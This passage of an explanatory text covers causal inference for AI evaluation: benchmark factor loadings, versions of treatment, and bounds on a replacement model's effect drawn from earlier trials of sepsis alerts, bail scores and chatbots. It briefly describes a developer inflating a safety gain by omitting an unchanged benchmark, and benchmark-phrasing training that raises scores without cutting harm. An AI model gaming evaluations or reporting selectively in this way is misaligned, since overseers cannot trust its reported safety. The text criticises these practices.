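Now suppose the three indicators are safety benchmarks that measure how well a model refuses direct harmful requests (loading 0.8), resists jailbreaks (0.6) and ignores instructions an attacker has planted in a web page (0.4). An analyst has estimated the loadings from many earlier models. A developer then gives one model extra safety training, which raises its first two scores by 0.40 and 0.30 standard deviations and leaves the third unchanged.

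The average score rises by 0.23. Since the average loading is 0.6, the analyst might conclude that the trait has risen by 0.23 / 0.6, or 0.39. If each unit of the trait went with 100 fewer incidents a year among earlier models, the analyst would forecast 39 fewer incidents a year. But if all the incidents come from planted instructions, the training prevents none of them, because it hasn't changed how the model responds to those instructions.

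The analyst also needs precise estimates to detect the problem. If the estimates of the three effects had independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.10, the test would give P = 0.18, even with known loadings. With standard errors of 0.05, it would give P = 0.001. Adding questions to the benchmarks would reduce only part of the error, because repeating the same training from a different random starting point may also change the results.

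Antidepressants, for example, affected some symptoms more than others in clinical trials. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) pooled 24 randomised trials in which clinicians rated a total of 5,313 patients on 17 symptoms. On a log-odds scale, the drugs lowered the ratings by 0.20 on average, but the effects on individual symptoms had a standard deviation of 0.18. For a similar symptom not on the rating scale, they predict an effect between −0.58 and +0.17, so the drugs could help a lot or make it slightly worse. Allowing for the choice of symptoms almost doubled the standard error of the average effect.

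The drugs had much larger effects on six core symptoms, such as low mood and guilt, than on the other eleven. A trial that measured only the core symptoms would therefore make the same drug look more effective. Likewise, the developer in the example could report a rise of 0.35 instead of 0.23 by leaving out the benchmark whose score did not change.

A drug that acts on a single trait can still affect some symptoms more than others. Gilbert and colleagues' model assumes that every symptom reflects depression equally strongly. If the six core symptoms reflect it more strongly than the rest, meaning they have higher loadings, such a drug would affect them more. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore divide each effect by the item's loading.

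Limits on a benchmark's range can also make one trait look like several. If the model already ignored 99% of planted instructions, the third score had almost no room to rise. In his 2024 talk, VanderWeele describes simulated data in which one trait produced six indicators. Three could not register low values, and the other three could not register high ones. Factor analysis decisively rejected a one-factor model, while a two-factor model fitted well. Some of the separate traits that latent-variable models find in benchmarks could arise in a similar way, if some tests distinguish only among weak models and others only among strong ones.

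The loadings can become outdated. If many developers adopt training that improves only the first two benchmarks, those two will start to correlate for a reason unrelated to the third. A factor model that fitted earlier AI models may then fit later ones badly.

### Different ways of raising the same score

A score's link to harm may have a causal interpretation even when the score sums up many traits. VanderWeele's approach comes from work on exposures such as body mass index. People can lower their body mass index from 30 to 25 through exercise, diet or surgery, and each may affect the risk of death differently. He treats these methods as different versions of one treatment and gives each version its own potential outcome.

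For AI, let A be the score, K the version (how the developer reached the score, or the full set of traits behind it) and C the measured confounders. Then

$$E[Y \mid A=a, C=c] = \sum_k E[Y(k) \mid C=c]\; P(K=k \mid A=a, C=c)$$

The right side is the average harm if each model received a version at random, in the proportions found among models with that score. Comparing two scores is therefore like comparing two groups in an imaginary trial where each group has its own mix of versions.

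Suppose low-scoring models cause an average of 20 incidents a year. Some developers raise the score with broad safety training, which cuts incidents to 8. Others train the model on the benchmark's phrasing, which raises the score equally but leaves incidents at 20. If three-quarters of the high-scoring models had the broad training, they average 11 incidents, and a high score appears to prevent 9. If only a quarter had it, they average 17, and a high score appears to prevent 3. Each figure is correct for its mix of models, but neither is the effect of broad training, which prevents 12 incidents, or of training on the benchmark's phrasing, which prevents none.

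An analyst can treat several methods as one intervention if they have the same average effect on the outcome being studied. Two training runs that differ only in the order of their examples probably qualify. An output filter and safety training could count as one intervention in a study of fraud through a company's app, since they might prevent equal amounts of it, but not in a study of harm from stolen model weights, where only the training could help. If the methods' effects differ, the analyst can still forecast harm from the score as long as the mix of methods stays the same.

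The formula requires exchangeability and consistency for the versions instead of the score. It also requires the score to carry no further information about harm once the analyst knows the version and the confounders. This last condition fails if developers add filters in response to the score, as in the earlier table. VanderWeele discusses a similar case, in which a doctor's comment on a measurement leads a patient to change their behaviour. He solves the problem by counting the measurement itself as part of the version.

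He acknowledges that the interpretation is of limited use when nobody knows what the versions are, because researchers then can't run the imaginary trial and have trouble judging whether they have measured the right confounders. The interpretation also changes with the variables a study adjusts for. For example, if a study of body mass index adjusts for exercise, the mix of versions no longer differs in exercise between the groups.

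More data do not solve this problem. In a British study of 3.6 million people, never-smokers with a body mass index of 30 had 1.21 times the death rate of those with an index of 25, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.22. The estimate is precise, but it does not show what would happen to someone who lost the weight through surgery.

The harm a model causes may depend on whether its developer reached a given score through broad training or benchmark-specific training. Writing Y(90) for the harm caused by any model that scores 90 ignores this difference, because it assumes that all such models would cause the same harm. With records of how each developer reached its score, and enough models of each kind, an analyst could estimate the effects of the two types of training separately.

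## Predicting a replacement model's effect from an earlier trial

A hospital that replaces its alert software with a better-scoring version has outcome data only for the old version, if it has any. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns staff at hundreds of American hospitals when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests scored the first version between 0.47 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found scores of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 over 227,091 hospital stays, although a low share of its many alerts were correct. These figures measure how well the model predicts sepsis, but they don't measure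 whether its alerts save lives.

A randomised trial can show a model's effect, but it is slow. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial designed for 45 wards, with 65,250 patients over about two years. Software calculates alerts on every ward from the start but hides them from staff. Every two months, it begins showing them on five more wards, chosen in random order. A developer could release a new version in that time. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what a trial of the old model can show about a new one not yet tested on patients.

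### Outcomes that depend on the output and on trust

Chen and Oberst write a patient's outcome as Y(a, m), where a is the model's output (1 for an alert, 0 for silence) and m is the model's measured performance, such as the share of its alerts that are correct. Performance matters because staff learn how far to trust a model. A nurse may respond at once to an alert from a reliable system but finish another task first if most of the system's alerts are false. Y(1, 0.6) can therefore differ from Y(1, 0.1) even though the nurse sees the same alert. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) provides some experimental support for this, finding that a classifier's accuracy affected people's trust in it more than the faithfulness of its explanations did.

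Suppose one group of hospitals gets alerts for every patient and another gets none. Staff in the first group would soon ignore the alerts, so the trial would be little help in predicting the effect of a useful model. Yet leaving out m would make the trial look sufficient to evaluate any alert model, because it records what happens to every kind of patient with and without an alert.

If the new model is π, its output for a patient with vital signs X is π(X) and its performance is m(π), the quantity to estimate is

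$$E\big[\,Y(\pi(X),\, m(\pi))\,\big]$$

This is what the average outcome would have been if the hospitals had used the new model, π. The analyst can run π on the vital signs recorded in the old trial to get its output for every trial patient. The analyst does not know what would have happened under π to patients for whom its output differs from that of every model in the trial.

Chen and Oberst make three assumptions about outcomes, with higher values of Y being better:

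- *Better performance never worsens the outcome for a given output.* If m < m′, then Y(a, m) ≤ Y(a, m′).
- *One output is neutral.* For some output a₀, here silence, Y(a₀, m) is the same for every m. When the model is silent, staff act as if they had no model, so the trial's control group shows what happens.
- *Outcomes have known limits.* Y lies between a minimum and a maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

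Even if the performance assumption holds, a better-performing model may not be better for patients overall, because a new model usually also changes who gets an alert.

### Bounds for a higher and a lower threshold

In this invented example, a model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The trial compared alerting on scores above 60 with not alerting at all. The hospital is now considering a threshold of 80 or 40.

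| Risk score | Share of patients | Who get sepsis | Survival without an alert | Survival with the trial's alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 50% | – | 98% | Never alerted |
| 40–60 | 20% | 10% | 90% | Never alerted |
| 60–80 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| Above 80 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Overall survival is 89% without alerts and 91% with the trial's model. That model's alerts are correct 30% of the time. Raising the threshold to 80 would increase this to 50%, and lowering the threshold to 40 would reduce it to 22%.

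With the higher threshold, 90% of patients get no alert. Silence is neutral, so the trial shows what would happen to them, and they contribute 0.5 × 98 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 80, or 83 percentage points, to overall survival. The other 10% get an alert from a model that staff trust more than the trial's. Between 70% and 100% of them should survive, which adds 7 to 10 points. Overall survival is therefore between 90% and 93%.

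This is definitely better than no alerts, but it may be better or worse than the 91% from the existing model. Patients with scores between 60 and 80 lose their alerts, which lowers overall survival by one point. The change increases overall survival only if the extra trust raises survival among the riskiest patients from 70% to more than 80%.

The lower threshold leaves far more uncertainty. Patients below 40 contribute 49 points, as before. Those between 40 and 60 now get an alert, but no patients in that range got one in the trial, so their survival could be anything from 0 to 100%, which adds between 0 and 20 points. Patients above 60 did get alerts in the trial, but the new model is less reliable than the trial's, so the trial gives only an upper limit on their survival, worth 24 points. Overall survival therefore lies between 49% and 49 + 20 + 24, or 93%.

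A larger trial would not narrow this range, because it would still contain no alerts for patients between 40 and 60 (a failure of positivity). Hospitals can't easily avoid this by randomising individual alerts, since staff would stop trusting a system that raised some at random. Chen and Oberst prove that their limits are as narrow as their assumptions allow.

An analyst could narrow the range for survival with the lower threshold to 89–93% by assuming that an alert never leaves a patient worse off than no alert. Chen and Oberst suggest a similar assumption, but it is not a safe default. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a review, describes a trial in which alerts increased deaths at non-teaching hospitals. The trial's researchers thought the effect was real and possibly caused by unnecessary intravenous treatment in some patients.

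The hospital could instead run a smaller trial on patients whom only the new model rates as high risk. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design, reusing old results for patients whom both models rate as high risk. In a simulated series of breast cancer screening trials, this cut enrolment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million. The saving depends on how often the models agree. In one comparison of sepsis models, an older model also picked 64.8% of the 5% of patients that a new model rated most at risk. In a comparison of breast cancer models trained to predict different things, the overlap was only 2.5%.

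Nercessian and colleagues assume that patients do equally well whenever two models give the same output, which ignores the effect of staff's trust in the model. In the example, their assumption would put survival with the higher threshold at exactly 90%, and the hospital would conclude that the change would cause more deaths. That conclusion could be wrong if staff respond faster to the more reliable alerts.

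### How a trial of two models can refute the assumptions

If the trial had included thresholds of both 60 and 80, patients with scores above 80 would have received an alert from either model. The model with the threshold of 80 is more reliable, so these patients should do at least as well with it. If 65% survived with that model and 70% with the other, and chance could not explain the gap, the performance assumption would be false.

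The assumption that going without an alert has no effect on patients is just as easy to check. Patients who score below 60 get no alert in either group of the original trial, so 95.7% of them should survive in both. A rate of 94% in the hospitals with alerts would suggest that the assumption is wrong. Perhaps staff take the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe, or alerts about other patients use up their time.

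The assumptions can be false even when these tests pass, because the tests compare averages while the assumptions concern each patient. Benefits to some patients could hide harm to others. The next model may also perform much better or worse than any in the trial. Chen and Oberst still recommend testing several models that differ in whom they flag and how well they perform, to allow these checks and to cover more of the ways later versions might behave.

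The performance assumption can plausibly fail because people pay less attention when they trust a system. In a field experiment summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged applications less accurately and put in less effort than those with the lower-quality AI. The experiment tests the assumption directly only if both groups saw the same recommendations, but it is a good reason to test the assumption before relying on the bounds.

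### A more accurate model with worse outcomes

Chen and Oberst simulated a trial with four equal-sized groups of patients. The probability of developing the disease is 90% in group 0 and 70%, 60% and 50% in the others. An alert raises the probability of survival by 10 percentage points in group 0, where doctors are already watching closely, and by 50 points in the other groups. Trust in the model adds a further 0.1 × m to the probability of survival for patients who get an alert, where m is the model's accuracy.

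The simulated trial had 5,000 patients and compared two models with no alerts. The following figures come from the probabilities that Chen and Oberst chose, and the bounds ignore sampling error:

| Model | Groups that get alerts | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | None | 32.5% | 30.0% | In the trial |
| Trial model 1 | 1 | 42.5% | 43.6% | In the trial |
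| Trial model 2 | 2 and 3 | 37.5% | 56.9% | In the trial |
| New model A | 1, 2 and 3 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4–82.5% |
| New model B | 0 and 1 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1–62.5% |

Model B is much more accurate than model A, but survival is 23 points lower with it. It gains accuracy by flagging patients in group 0, who benefit little, but it misses patients in groups 2 and 3, who would benefit a lot.

The bounds show that model A is better than model B, even though neither was in the trial, because A's lower limit of 70.4% is above B's upper limit of 62.5%. A is also certain to do better than everything in the trial. The bounds don't settle whether B is better than trial model 2, mostly because nobody in group 0 ever received an alert. Chen and Oberst chose the numbers to make higher accuracy go with worse outcomes, so the simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

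### Using the correct answer for each patient

The bounds for the lower threshold treat a correct new alert and a false alarm alike, since the trial contains neither. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow them by using the correct answer for each case, such as whether the patient really had the disease. They assume that a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. If Z is the correct answer and z′ is any other answer, then for any levels of performance m and m′,

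$$Y(z, m) \ge Y(z', m') \quad \text{when } Z = z$$

In the hospital example, 10% of the patients with scores between 40 and 60 have sepsis, and the old model gave no alert for any patient in this group. Suppose that without an alert, 63% of those with sepsis survive, as do 93% of the rest. A new model that alerts for the whole group corrects the old model's error on the patients with sepsis, so their survival should be at least 63%. Its alerts are false alarms for the rest, whose survival should be at most 93%. The group's survival therefore lies between 0.1 × 63% + 0.9 × 0% = 6.3% and 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 93% = 93.7%.

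That is only slightly better than the original range of 0 to 100%. Correct alerts now have a useful lower limit, but false alarms, which make up nine in ten of the new alerts, still have none. The method is therefore more useful for models whose new alerts are mostly correct.

Zhang and colleagues also change how trust works. Chen and Oberst assume that more trust never hurts, but a doctor who trusts a model is also more likely to follow its mistakes. The revised assumption is that better performance helps, or at least does no harm, when the output is correct, and has the opposite effect when the output is wrong:

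$$m < m' \;\Rightarrow\; \begin{cases} Y(z, m) \le Y(z, m') & \text{when } Z = z \\ Y(z', m) \ge Y(z', m') & \text{when } Z = z \end{cases}$$

This fits one explanation of the recruiter experiment, that people check a good system's mistakes less carefully, but it does not cover every way that trust can do harm. The revised assumption would also fail if staff responded less carefully even to correct alerts from a better model.

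Performance can also differ between kinds of patient, so Zhang and colleagues let m, the new model's performance, depend on the patient's characteristics. But a doctor's trust right after the update still reflects the old model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a model's advice about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate overall but makes its errors on elderly patients. The bounds are more believable once staff have had time to learn where the new model fails.

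Dividing patients into subgroups makes performance harder to measure. Suppose 40% of one model's alerts about elderly patients are correct, compared with 45% of another model's, and the hospital checks 100 separate alerts from each. The hospital would rank the two models in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and could then mistake an upper limit for a lower one. Chen and Oberst assume performance is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the data, and prove that their estimated limits approach the correct ones as the sample grows, provided the models' performances are rarely almost equal and the estimates improve fast enough.

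Their method also requires that the model's output doesn't change the correct answer. This holds for a fracture on an X-ray, which is there regardless of the software's output. It is doubtful for a model that predicts sepsis hours ahead, because an early alert could lead to treatment that prevents the sepsis. The alert would then look like a false alarm.

### Simulated alerts for judges

Zhang and colleagues tested their bounds with records of 1,891 defendants from an experiment in which some judges saw a risk score from 1 to 6 before deciding on bail. They simulated how judges would respond to an alert, assuming that more precise models would influence them more. The outcome, scored from 0 to 1, was higher if the defendant appeared in court and slightly lower if the judge required bail, so false alarms could reduce it.

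| Earlier data | New model's rule for an alert | Defendants alerted | Width of Chen and Oberst's range | Zhang and colleagues' range | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of alerts for scores above 3 | Score above 1 | 80.2% | 0.704 | 0.430–0.761 | 0.726 |
| Trial of alerts for scores above 3 | Redesigned score above 3 | 45.6% | 0.362 | 0.616–0.737 | 0.728 |
| No alerts ever used | Score above 3 | 28.1% | 0.281 | 0.624–0.764 | 0.696 |
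| No alerts ever used | Score above 1 | 80.2% | 0.802 | 0.349–0.803 | 0.695 |
| No alerts ever used, some correct answers missing | Score above 3 | 28.1% | 0.281 | 0.586–0.790 | 0.697 |

A rule's true value differs between experiments, so the rows do not show which rule is best. Every range contains the true value, and the new method's ranges are 27% to 67% narrower than Chen and Oberst's.

Without any earlier alerts, the width of Chen and Oberst's range is the share of people who would get one, because each alert's outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. The trial of alerts for scores above 3 narrows the range surprisingly little when the threshold falls to 1. The 52.1% of defendants with new alerts contribute 0.521 to the width. The 28.1% who got alerts in the trial contribute the other 0.183, because the new model is less precise and the trial gives only an upper limit for them.

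Most of the improvement comes from knowing the correct answers. The range from Chen and Oberst's method stayed at 0.704 even with separate performance figures for each age group. In all 100 repetitions of the same experiment, the new range contained the true value.

The experiment with missing answers is the most realistic. The correct answer here is whether a defendant would skip court if released without bail, which nobody can observe for people who had to post bail. Hiding those answers increased the width of the range from 0.140 to 0.204. The method's theory assumes that the recorded characteristics explain why answers are missing. That assumption did not hold here, so the good result may not carry over to other data. Neither paper has compared its bounds with the results of a second real trial.

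### What would carry over to general-purpose language models

Neither paper applies its method to a general-purpose language model, so this part is untested analysis. The two thresholds suggest which updates a trial could best predict the effects of. Suppose a trial compares people who have a chatbot with people who don't, and the next version refuses more requests. If people who are refused act like people without the chatbot, the control group shows what happens to them, as it does for patients who lose their alerts. If the next version instead helps with tasks the old one refused, the trial has no data on what people do with that help. The trial is therefore least informative about new abilities, which are often the main reason to worry about a release.

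Even a refusal may have an effect, because the person may reword the request until the model complies, or take the refusal as a sign that the idea is dangerous.

Models with open-ended outputs rarely agree. An alert is either on or off, but two chatbots almost never write the same reply. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that, for text, positivity means the old model could have produced anything the new one might write. Language models often technically satisfy this condition, because they give almost every text some small probability, but that doesn't help much. If the new model is on average 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of a reply's 300 words, it is over two million times (1.05³⁰⁰) as likely to write the whole reply, and inverse probability weighting would count that one conversation over two million times.

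*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating replies from a new language model is cheap, while getting trustworthy grades for them is expensive. Fresh replies avoid the extreme weights, but a grade still does not record what a person did after reading the reply.

Analysts could sort replies into a few categories, such as refusal, partial help and full help, and treat two replies in the same category as the same output. Models' outputs would then often match, but this approach assumes that replies in the same category have the same effect at a given level of performance. Two models may both write the fraudulent email that a user asks for, but one model's email may fool ten times as many people as the other's.

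Correctness is also hard to judge because many requests, such as those for advice on whether to leave a job, have no agreed correct answer. An automated grader can judge the replies, but its mistakes can make the bounds exclude the true value, not just widen them. If it labels a wrong reply as correct, the method uses a lower limit where it should use an upper one.

When users are malicious, the assumptions can have the wrong direction. Correct instructions for an attack do more damage than incorrect ones, and a criminal who trusts the model is more likely to act on them. An analyst could reverse both assumptions for requests that are clearly malicious. But a developer often can't tell whether a request comes from an attacker or a security researcher, and then the analyst doesn't know which direction to assume.

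Harm to third parties creates two further difficulties. A hospital trial can record the survival of every patient on its wards, but a trial of an AI model may miss the losses of fraud victims who are not participants. Other victims may belong to the control group, which would distort the comparison between groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that existing guidelines neglect such spillovers, and recommends randomising units that match how people affect each other. That can work for schools or companies, but online fraud is not confined to such units.

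Losses to third parties also have no obvious maximum. Suppose 1% of requests get a kind of reply that never appeared in the trial, and the worst plausible loss from one reply is $10 million. The upper limit on the average loss is then at least $100,000 per request, which is too high to help decide whether to release the model.

The method would fit a narrow medical chatbot better. Bean and colleagues' medical trial had a fixed list of actions with agreed right answers, and a mistake would mainly have hurt the person asking. An analyst could treat the chatbot's recommended action as its output. But what a person types to a chatbot depends on its earlier replies, whereas a patient's vital signs are on record whichever alert model the hospital uses. The analyst could use the old conversations to work out the new model's first reply to each person, but not the recommendation it would have reached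 after asking its own questions.
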